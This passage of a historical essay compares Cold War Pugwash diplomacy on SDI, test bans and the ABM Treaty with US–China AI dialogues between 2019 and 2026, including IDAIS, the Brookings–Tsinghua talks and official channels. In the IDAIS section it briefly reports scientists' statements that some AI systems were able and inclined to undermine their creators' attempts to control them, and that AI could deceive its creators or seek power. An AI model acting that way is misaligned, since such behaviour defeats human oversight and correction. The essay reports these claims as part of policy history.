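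In its statement, the Executive Committee called the ambiguity used to justify the broad interpretation "phony" and predicted "irreparable damage to the credibility of that country" if the United States persisted. It quoted the treaty's ban on developing, testing or deploying space-based systems, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

The committee was much gentler about a Soviet violation. The American government had complained about a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, because the treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In its statement, the committee named no Soviet breach and listed early-warning radars among the treaty's "genuine ambiguities", which the two governments should settle in their joint commission. The committee may have been thinking of American radars as well. But in 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze,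 the Soviet foreign minister, admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty, and the Soviets began to tear it down.

This is better evidence of one-sidedness than anything in Schlafly's column, though it does not show that Moscow wrote the statement. The committee was right about SDI and the treaty, but an American official who had spent years complaining about Krasnoyarsk would have had good reason to dismiss its statement.

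The newsletter also left it unclear who agreed with the committee. The statement said it was not a consensus of the workshop. But in his editorial in the same issue, Martin Kaplan, the Secretary General, wrote that there was little more to say about the treaty, "having agreed" that strict observance was essential and that the treaty forbade everything in SDI except restricted research.

Dorothy Hodgkin accepted the Lenin Peace Prize that year for her peace work and her presidency of Pugwash. Kaplan reported a quiet ceremony in Moscow and announced that the money from this and two other prizes would go to a foundation that supported Pugwash. One of those two prizes came from a foundation set up by Aristotle Onassis. Bertrand Russell had refused both Onassis's money and a World Peace Council prize, and Cyrus Eaton's Lenin Prize had embarrassed his colleagues. By 1987 Pugwash was trying to raise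 $3 million and had evidently become less selective about where its money came from.

In July 1987, some of Pugwash's leaders met in the village of Pugwash for the thirtieth anniversary of the first conference. They signed a declaration that listed support for the scientists' movements against SDI among the organisation's efforts, which made Pugwash sound like another campaign group. Cyrus Eaton's widow, Anne, and his former assistant, Betty Royon, also signed it.

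### How the administration treated the scientists

Reagan's government generally went ahead without the scientists who opposed SDI. It kept the programme, turned down Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests and defended its reading of the treaty, but it did not refuse to talk to these scientists. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, an announcement now in the Reagan Library, advertised a debate on SDI for 18 November, almost certainly in 1986. The speakers were to include William Tobey of the National Security Council and George Rathjens of MIT. Rathjens went to Pugwash meetings in Poland and Geneva the next year.

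There is little sign that the Reagan administration singled Pugwash out, and it seems to have published nothing like the Senate staff's 139-page attack of 1961. Pugwash was hardly its most troublesome scientific critic, since the Union of Concerned Scientists and the universities were campaigning at home. Government translators did record *Pravda*'s use of Pugwash, as in December 1985, when the newspaper reported that participants in a London symposium were of the "unanimous opinion" that SDI would escalate the arms race. *Pravda* may have supplied the unanimity itself, because Pugwash often denied speaking for everyone at its meetings.

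The Federation of American Scientists took more of a risk. It reported with satisfaction that Rowny had described a Soviet offer to limit SDI tests, for example by capping the brightness of lasers. This was the approach of John Pike, the Federation's director for space policy, and the Federation said it had succeeded in drawing Soviet attention to it. Someone looking for a compromise could call this brokering, but a supporter of SDI could equally have said that Americans were helping the Soviets bargain against their own president.

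The *Physics Today* review of Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* describes American and Soviet institutions as tending to dismiss such scientists as "amateurs". This seems right for the White House. It is less true of Moscow after Gorbachev took power in March 1985, because Velikhov had travelled to Britain with him a few months earlier and become one of his close advisers.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

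In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Washington had long objected that it could not check whether the Soviets were cheating. American opponents of a ban claimed that a country could make an explosion's seismic signal 300 times weaker by setting the bomb off in a huge cavern.

Seismologists thought they could better detect small nuclear tests by measuring faster vibrations than earthquake researchers normally used. In September 1979, a Norwegian station recorded both a distant earthquake and a Soviet test of only half a kiloton, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The earthquake is visible at 1.2 to 3.2 cycles a second, but the test stands out as a sharp spike, about 100 seconds into the recording, at 3.2 to 5.2 cycles.

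That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested an independent laboratory to detect nuclear tests, and von Hippel offered to look for Western partners. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (an American environmental group), proposed monitoring stations around the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Velikhov got government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. The first Americans reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. They and their Soviet colleagues set up three stations around the test site and put the permanent instruments in holes 100 metres deep to shield them from surface noise.

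The idea resembled the black boxes of 1962, but this time scientists installed the instruments, and Americans worked on Soviet soil. The Reagan administration did not stop them. The council's chairman, Adrian DeWind, used his government connections to speed up permits to send the seismometers to the Soviet Union and to build stations on federal land in Nevada. The Soviet seismologists had to wait two years before they could go to Nevada.

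The experiment mattered more to Congress than to Reagan. In August 1986 the House voted to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. The Senate took another six years to force a moratorium, and the talks Congress demanded with it led to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Von Hippel and colleagues, who are describing their own work, believe the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House. The vote did come within weeks of the Americans' arrival.

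Pugwash did not organise any of this. Joseph Rotblat and Kaplan belonged to a committee that called two scientific forums in Moscow in these years, where Hodgkin heard about the monitoring's progress. But Velikhov, an environmental group and the Federation of American Scientists handled the decisive arrangements. Spencer, a member of Canadian Pugwash, sees a clearer Pugwash influence on conventional defence. She writes that Georgi Arbatov, an adviser to Gorbachev, learned about "non-offensive defence" from a group of Pugwashites led by the Danish scholar Anders Boserup. Arbatov promoted this idea in Moscow of arranging conventional forces so that they could defend a country but not easily invade another.

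### Untying the package

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev would not agree to them unless Reagan confined SDI to the laboratory. This linkage, which Soviet negotiators called the "package", had stalled talks on medium-range missiles in Europe earlier that year, according to the State Department's history *Milestones*.

At a forum in Moscow in mid-February 1987, two months after his release from exile, Sakharov argued against the "package", the Soviet policy of making missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI. He said the Soviet Union could safely cut its missiles without those limits because SDI was unlikely to work and Congress would probably lose interest in it once disarmament began. If the Americans deployed it anyway, Moscow could stop the cuts, build mobile missiles and develop weapons against SDI's space stations.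 He thought this would cost about as much as continuing the arms race under the package.

Velikhov, Gorbachev's best-known scientific adviser, publicly defended the package that month when he and another Soviet expert argued at length against Sakharov. *Pravda* reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but left out his criticism of the package. Sakharov had expected the authorities to use his presence for propaganda but thought speaking in public was worth it.

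About two weeks later Gorbachev offered a separate treaty on medium-range missiles. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) describes this as the first of several large Soviet concessions. The treaty of December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Gorbachev had done only part of what Sakharov wanted, because Sakharov also wanted to separate cuts in long-range missiles from the dispute over SDI.

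Von Hippel (2017), in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, credits Sakharov's argument with some influence on the Soviet leadership. The timing fits, but the arguments in a Politburo discussion published by the National Security Archive were mostly political. Yegor Ligachev, a senior party leader, asked what the Soviets would lose by taking the missiles out of the package. The defence minister mentioned British and French missiles. Gorbachev replied that there would be no war with Britain or France, and that removing the Soviet missiles "would change absolutely nothing" there. He also wanted to win over public opinion and put pressure on Washington.

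According to Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, a minister who met Gorbachev in 1987 to discuss SDI recalled that Gorbachev was not interested in the technical details of missiles. A technical paper alone is therefore unlikely to have changed his mind. His lack of interest may also have made him more dependent on people like Velikhov and Sagdeev, who could tell him that the Soviet Union had an affordable answer to SDI.

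SDI's defenders instead credit it with the Soviet concessions, arguing that Soviet leaders feared an expensive competition they would lose. This account has some merit. Gorbachev cared enough about SDI to let it block an agreement at Reykjavik, and in the Politburo discussion he spoke of needing the medium-range missiles to delay its deployment. Sakharov also badly misjudged Soviet strength when he said, less than five years before the Soviet Union broke up, that there was no chance the arms race could make it collapse politically or economically.

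The argument that fear of SDI drove Gorbachev fits the events of February 1987 poorly. That month he stopped insisting that Reagan give up SDI before they could remove the medium-range missiles, although Reagan had not given it up. If fear had been driving him, he would more likely have held on to his bargaining chips. Sakharov said at the time that SDI was impeding the negotiations, and the impasse of 1986 supports his view. SDI may have given Gorbachev another reason to want an end to the arms race, but it also delayed the treaty that he and Reagan signed.

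### The Nobel Peace Prize of 1995

The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 1995 Peace Prize to Rotblat and Pugwash for their efforts "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics" and eventually to eliminate them. The committee also meant the award as a protest against French and Chinese nuclear tests. Evangelista and colleagues write that Pugwash had rarely attracted attention in the United States except as a target of red-baiting, and cite a hostile *Wall Street Journal* column by George Melloan published that October.

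Eric Breindel attacked the award in the Washington Examiner. He quoted Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official under Reagan, who conceded that most members might simply have been dupes but said Pugwash had made them "unwitting tools of the Kremlin". Pierre Lellouche, a French member of parliament, called Pugwash a Soviet propaganda tool and said he was "perfectly scandalized". He had advised Jacques Chirac, the president whose tests the committee was protesting against. Breindel admitted that only Soviet documents or surviving participants could show whether Moscow had created or nurtured the organisation.

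In a 1998 lecture, Rotblat conceded that a few Soviet participants "were obviously sent to push the party line", but said that most were genuine scientists and behaved like it. He overstated how freely the others could speak, since the party had approved and instructed them as well.

Gorbachev acknowledged that Pugwash had influenced him while he led the Soviet Union. He was better placed to know than Gaffney, but his acknowledgement does not identify a particular decision that Pugwash affected. He also had reason to prefer being remembered as persuaded by scientists rather than beaten by SDI. Breindel accused Pugwash of serving Moscow, but he also wrote that Reagan had not listened to it. If Breindel and Gorbachev were both right, Pugwash influenced the Soviet leader more than the American president it was accused of trying to mislead.

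## Dialogues between American and Chinese scientists on AI, 2019–2026

American and Chinese experts have held unofficial talks about AI and national security since October 2019. Participants recalled at a public event, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), that the talks grew out of a forum at Tsinghua University in July 2019. Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired a security studies centre at Tsinghua. The two institutions agreed to bring experts together.

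Scientists have since set up other dialogues, and the two governments have begun to discuss AI. Some participants in the unofficial dialogues have claimed part of the credit for the government talks, as Pugwash scientists did for the test ban. In both cases, the evidence is mostly the participants' own accounts.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, gave two reasons for them. He worried about an arms race in which each country built up its military AI because the other was doing so, while the two hardly spoke about it. He also thought that rules on nuclear weapons had begun between the superpowers and then spread, and he hoped rules on AI would do the same.

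By January 2025 the two teams had met eleven times, online during the pandemic and otherwise in third countries. The Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings. Its founder, Andrew Forrest, is an Australian who made his fortune in iron ore, much of it sold to China.

Most of the participants who have spoken publicly about the talks are former officials or security specialists, and few of them build AI. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden. Linus Pauling, who complained about military specialists at Pugwash, would have objected to them here too. But the talks were about weapons and crises, and people who had worked on these in government knew what a government might accept.

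In August 2024 the two sides published a glossary of AI terms, because they had found that neither could be sure what the other meant. If one delegation used "autonomous weapon" for any weapon that picks its own targets, and the other only for a weapon that nobody can switch off, they could agree to ban autonomous weapons and still disagree about which existing weapons the ban covered.

Outsiders learn little else about the discussions. Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre said the experts had talked about how military AI identifies targets, whether its use complies with international law, and how safe the systems and their training data are. She thought they had met their original aim of understanding each other better, but admitted tension between the two countries had limited their progress.

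In the Brookings Institution's podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an MIT researcher and former American official who has taken part in the talks for seven years, said that they let outsiders explore ideas for serving officials, who have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, while governments keep "total deniability". He hoped that the participants had better ideas than diplomats, but did not claim that they had better access. His colleague Ryan Hass added that the talks can suddenly become more productive after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. That may well be true, but it makes it hard for people outside the talks to judge whether a dialogue without visible results is worth continuing.

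Other groups hold similar talks. American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the first official talks, and DefenseScoop (2024) quoted an American participant, retired general Jack Shanahan, as saying that AI was "just too important right now". In October 2025 former officials, academics and people from industry met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. They spoke off the record, so readers cannot see who argued for what, but *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025) includes the text they agreed on and a list of the delegates.

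Some contacts are even less formal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes American experts who spoke about losing control of AI at forums in Shanghai and Beijing, and also talked to people privately "in the hallways, over meals". Joseph Rotblat defended Pugwash in much the same way in 1963, and included swimming among his examples of informal contact.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

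In October 2023 four computer scientists convened a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before a British government summit on AI safety. They were Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS resembles early Pugwash more than the Brookings talks do, because eminent scientists lead it and every meeting has produced a public statement.

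The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, runs the dialogues and accepts no money from companies' AI laboratories, according to the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. It depends on foundations. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Good Ventures lists two more, totalling $1,167,513, which Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy had earlier paid for the literature review on Pugwash and been struck by how little the conferences cost.

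The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the best-known statement. It set out "red lines" to prohibit AI systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories presented these to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this did not commit the officials to any action, and the organisers had hoped for such a response.

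By the scientists' own account, developers had reached or crossed at least two of the red lines within about two years of their being set. In July 2025 the participants in a meeting in Shanghai stated that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for an international body to help verify that developers respected such limits. By April 2026 they were warning that AI could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser.

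The website lists twenty-five signatories of the Beijing statement. About half worked in China, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, whose companies build the kind of AI the statement would restrict. Only about four worked at American institutions, and several of the best-known Western signatories, such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, were in Canada. Having prominent Western participants from outside the United States probably makes it easier to hold meetings when relations between Washington and Beijing are bad, but a Canadian professor cannot report to the White House as Jerome Wiesner did.

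A later meeting, in Venice in September 2024, attracted a wider mix of insiders. The signatories of its statement included a researcher at Anthropic, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI and a senior official of a Singaporean government agency. They asked states to treat AI safety as a "global public good", to prepare jointly for emergencies, and to pay for research on ways to check developers' and governments' claims about their systems. On the second day, policymakers and a former president of Ireland joined the scientists to discuss how to carry out these proposals.

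### What the London statement asks of governments

The most recent meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum held it with an Oxford University institute, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The head of the Forum had visited Yao's college at Tsinghua the month before, so participants also had contact outside the meeting.

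All four founders signed, and each has more than one role. Bengio chairs an international scientific report on AI safety. Zhang is a former president of Baidu, a Chinese technology company. Yao runs two parts of Tsinghua, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also names him among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025. It lists Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who had signed earlier statements, as leaders too. Nothing in the statement suggests that Yao's signature indicates what Beijing would accept, though an American reader could be tempted to read it that way rather than as one scientist's opinion.

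The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They thought some damage was now likely, because preparations had started too late. Their recommendations, which Tsinghua University published in full on 27 May, are unusually detailed for a statement of this kind.

On cyberattacks, the signatories want governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and to develop their own ability to test advanced AI. They want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger tests before release and, if necessary, a delay. During the delay, developers would let trusted defenders use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. The signatories want this agreement to be a "legal compact" because they do not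 think voluntary promises are enough. They also call it "essential" for the leading AI countries to have arrangements for sharing information about threats.

On biology, they ask governments to require companies that make custom DNA to check every order for dangerous sequences. They also want developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the data used to train open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can easily remove other safeguards from these models, and developers cannot recall a model after releasing it.

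This last group of demands would be awkward for China, whose companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models. Yao and Zhang deserve some credit for signing anyway. But the signatories avoided the harder subject of the two governments' own conduct. They wrote about criminals, terrorists and other "non-state actors", and did not ask the American or Chinese government to restrain its own cyberattacks or its military use of AI. Either government could carry out most of their recommendations at home without trusting the other.

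### Pugwash and the Rome Declaration

Pugwash has taken up AI mainly because of its effect on nuclear weapons. It held an open session on disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons at its Hiroshima conference in November 2025.

On 13 July 2026, Pugwash brought twenty specialists, some of them from industry, to Rome for a one-day workshop. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) presents the results as a range of views, not a consensus. The participants worried that keeping a person "in the loop" might not mean much. If AI chooses which information an officer sees, sets out the options and leaves only a few minutes to decide, the officer may approve a nuclear strike without exercising real judgment. They suggested practical measures, such as restricting unannounced software updates and having states agree not to attack each other's nuclear command systems.

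Many of the same concerns came up the next day at a much larger and more public event, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. More than two hundred people attended, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). A group of Nobel laureates started the assembly with International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Peace Prize in 1985. Pugwash was an organising partner, according to its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. The Vatican hosted the first two days, and on 16 July over a dozen laureates signed a declaration at Rome's city hall.

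The Rome Declaration was open advocacy. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that its signatories call for the elimination of nuclear weapons and for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations. The participants in the first Pugwash conference had, in effect, also called for eliminating nuclear weapons. The signatories reject the idea that fear of mutual destruction can provide lasting security. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence could hardly sign the declaration, though it might accept the demand for human control.

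The word "reckless" is convenient in a declaration but would work poorly in a treaty, because every government will consider its own use of AI careful. Three days earlier, the participants in the Pugwash workshop had been more precise. They doubted that any single treaty could govern AI, but thought states could agree early on a few basic rules, above all that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Pugwash is still trying to be both a broker and an advocate, and it acted as both in Rome within one week.

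Scientists from the AI dialogues also campaign in public. On 30 April 2026, less than two weeks after the London meeting, Xue Lan and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark spoke about the danger of human extinction at a Capitol Hill meeting chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI that can carry out cyberattacks. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they also wanted it to keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign and blames the recent incidents mainly on bad engineering. Meeting only the signatories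 of these appeals might therefore give the impression that AI scientists agree more than they do.

### The official talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans said they had raised China's "misuse of AI", while the Chinese said they had rebuked Washington for its restrictions on Chinese AI (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). The two sides issued no joint statement.

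Hass later called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, but China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) says the meeting followed months of preparation. Both can be right if the officials spent those months without agreeing on what to discuss, as the two accounts of the meeting suggest. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also concludes that the meeting produced no meaningful progress, but argues for trying again.

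The two presidents made more progress in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments held no further official talks on AI during the rest of Biden's term or the first sixteen months of Trump's.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. Anthropic's model Mythos, released in April, had alarmed officials in both countries by showing that AI could carry out cyberattacks at a new level. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese ambassador in Washington spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

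Some American supporters of the talks had aims other than cooperation. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, argued that talking would help Washington understand China's weaknesses in AI and "how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade a sceptic in Congress, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it reason to say less.

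In September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed a way for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's term for advanced AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a vaguer Chinese account, according to which the two countries "can continue their dialogue" and AI must stay under human control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

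Lonergan thinks these steps shouldn't be called arms control, since they limit nothing and include no inspections. She compares them to Cold War measures that helped rivals avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1987. The centers exchange short messages in a fixed format, day and night, about missile launches and other matters covered by treaties.

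Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out a problem with copying Cold War arrangements. A government knows when it launches its own missile, but it may not know what a company's AI has done until the company admits it. Al-Sayed works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which once campaigned against Reagan's missile defence, and she wants stricter regulation of AI companies. The argument suits her, but it is correct. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, the US government might first learn of it from the Chinese government.

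The White House had promised another exchange by November 2026, the month of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Shortly before the summit, Al-Sayed wrote that Trump and Xi might discuss the incident channel there. The two governments had agreed in September to have such a channel, but she was still waiting to see whether they could settle on a mechanism to put it into practice.

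### Whether the unofficial talks influenced the governments

The Lima agreement of 2024 is the most promising case. Two months later, Kahl told the Brookings audience that the American and Chinese experts had agreed on human control over nuclear launches, among other points, and that he and his colleagues were proud that the two presidents had "endorsed this principle". Forrest, whose foundation paid for the talks, claimed more for them than the experts did, as Cyrus Eaton had done for Pugwash. He said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary."

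The timing fits, since the glossary came out three months before Lima. But the US government had already adopted human control as policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, when Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon. The idea may therefore have come into the unofficial talks from the American government, where Kahl was one of the people who knew it best. Only the Chinese government still had to be persuaded to make a joint statement.

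The talks could have helped with that. Chinese experts with good connections, including a former vice foreign minister, heard the case for the principle and could have reported that the Americans meant it. Mikhail Millionshchikov may have done something similar in Moscow before the missile defence treaty. But American diplomats could also have made the case directly, and China gave up little by promising not to give a machine control of its nuclear weapons. No published Chinese document shows which of these mattered. The claim that the dialogue contributed is plausible, but for now it rests on the participants' word.

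The link between the London statement and the Beijing summit is weaker. The scientists warned about non-state actors in April, and Bessent wanted to discuss the same danger in May. Officials may not have seen the statement by then unless a participant had given it to them, because Tsinghua's text is dated 27 May. Mythos is a better explanation for the shared concern, because it frightened the scientists and the officials at about the same time, and both groups could see for themselves that hackers would want such a model.

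On 3 September 2026, Xiao Qian, a well-placed Chinese expert, proposed in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that the two governments begin with "designated AI emergency contact points". Less than three weeks later, Washington proposed a similar incident channel. The Americans did not need her to suggest it, since they could copy the US–Soviet nuclear risk reduction centres of 1987. At most, the unofficial talks may have helped them guess that Beijing would not refuse.

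The careers of Yao, Xue and Zeng suggest a different sort of influence. They signed IDAIS statements before China's AI safety institute existed and later became its leaders, so they can now bring what they learn abroad into a body that represents China on AI safety. The dialogues probably did not get them these positions. Yao was already China's most honoured computer scientist, and the government would have considered him anyway.

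Xiao makes only modest claims for the unofficial talks. She writes that experts have already discussed many of the technical questions, and that the main obstacles are political, such as new sanctions imposed just before a meeting. She also complains that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and wants them to be able to talk without worrying about their next visa.

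## Suspicion of participants in the AI dialogues, and how far the Pugwash comparison holds

American researchers with Chinese colleagues had reasons to be careful before anyone invited them to a dialogue on AI. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute Chinese theft of trade secrets. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said it would include theft from "research labs and universities". The department ended the programme in February 2022, but by then it had frightened many of the people who would be most useful in talks between the two countries.

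### The China Initiative and its effects

MIT Technology Review had counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases by December 2021, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025). *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cites the same article but says the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen of them. Its figure of 150 may mistakenly include defendants who were not academics. The figure of two dozen looks right, since Physics World also reports more than twenty court cases against scientists of Chinese descent, most of which ended in acquittals or hung juries.

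Federal prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with failing to disclose Chinese connections. *‘It Won’t Take Long Until It’s My Turn’* (Tong, 2025) describes his arrest at home in January 2021, in front of his wife and daughter. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. A year later the prosecutors dropped all the charges. Losing a good part of one's working life to a case, even after winning it, would have been a familiar pattern to Edward Condon's colleagues in the 1950s.

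Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department official who ended the programme, said in *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022) that real security concerns had driven the department's work and that it had recently prosecuted four espionage cases involving China. But he thought that grouping cases under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. From then on, his division would supervise the academic cases itself and look for evidence of intent. The espionage cases concerned military and government secrets, so they resemble Klaus Fuchs's spying more than a professor's failure to mention a Chinese grant on a form.

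Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities in the programme's last months. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over paperwork mistakes.

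These figures are probably too high. The researchers ran the survey for an association that scientists had founded in response to Chen's arrest, and people who felt strongly were more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the likely biases would exaggerate the harm. They also found that Chinese-origin scientists had been going home in growing numbers for years before 2018, though in most fields the rate rose faster from then on.

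Publication records show a more modest effect. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined a parallel set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research. It compared two groups of life scientists: those who had published with Chinese colleagues before the investigations, and those who had published only with other foreigners. After 2018 the number of papers by the first group fell by about 2 per cent relative to the second, and citations to their papers fell by about 10 per cent. In interviews, several scientists said they were less willing to start new projects with people in China.

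*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison across science and engineering. After 2019, scientists who had worked with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 per cent less federal money per year than matched colleagues who had not. They were also slightly more likely to stop publishing, particularly in fields such as engineering and computing. Many changed their research topics, as Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Changing topics reduced the loss of funding for some, but not for scientists of Asian descent or those in the most sensitive fields. The loss does not prove that agencies rejected these scientists' applications, because many may have stopped applying.

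None of these studies measured who accepts an invitation to a dialogue. But dialogues benefit from people who know both countries, as Eugene Rabinowitch knew Russia and America, and in the US–China dialogues these people have the most to fear from attending. Some have left the United States. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced his return to China in 2019 and later headed Peking University's AI institute.

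The fear continued after the China Initiative ended. China Focus' *Fears of a China Initiative Revival Stir Anxiety Among Chinese American Academics* describes the reaction to the FBI's court-authorised search of Indiana University professor Xiaofeng Wang's home in March 2025. By August, Tong writes, officials were considering whether to revive the initiative.

### The Sanders panel and its critics

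In April 2026 American politicians attacked Senator Bernie Sanders's Capitol Hill panel with Chinese AI experts. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke over the internet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), so neither needed a visa.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and compared this to asking Hugo Chávez for economic advice, according to Domino Theory. According to a Particle News summary, House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford called Sanders a threat to national security, though nobody had publicly found any breach of intelligence. In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down with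 each other.

Fox News made the most specific charge, reporting that Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry and that Zeng has ties to the same committee. The report was accurate, and these links were publicly known. In 1961, US Senate staff had also correctly described who chose the Soviet delegates to Pugwash. In both cases, the critics had good reason to be sceptical of what the participants said, but not to ignore it.

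Xue told the panel that people first had to give up the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the two countries, as Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports. This would have pleased Beijing, but also many Americans who want stricter rules for AI companies. Max Tegmark, also on the panel, rejected competition with China as an excuse for harmful chatbots. The fact that Xue's argument suits the Chinese government is therefore weak evidence that the government ordered it.

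Bessent had a reasonable point. Asking foreigners to advise on American regulation is different from negotiating with them, and Sanders was also calling for a pause on new AI data centres, which would hold back American companies even if China did nothing. But Bessent was soon involved in talks with China himself. When he proposed a warning system for AI incidents that September, he said more transparency between the two leading AI powers was "very important" (quoted by Lonergan), which the scientists on Sanders's panel could also have said.

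Other politicians have focused on funding. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate what he called a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party, that was turning Americans against data centres. Prokerala's *US Senator seeks probe into China-linked AI campaign* (2026) reports that he also thought Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that in September two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, alleged that Beijing was using tax-exempt groups to turn Americans against data centres.

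These complaints concern data centres, but the scientists' dialogues also depend on charitable money. A hostile investigator could easily claim that Andrew Forrest paid for the Brookings talks to please the Chinese buyers of his iron ore, and that Open Philanthropy recommended grants to the International Dialogues so that scientists would share its worries about catastrophe. Neither charge would mean much without evidence that the money affected what participants said. The grants are public, so anyone can look for that evidence.

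### Travel permission and the Chinese participants

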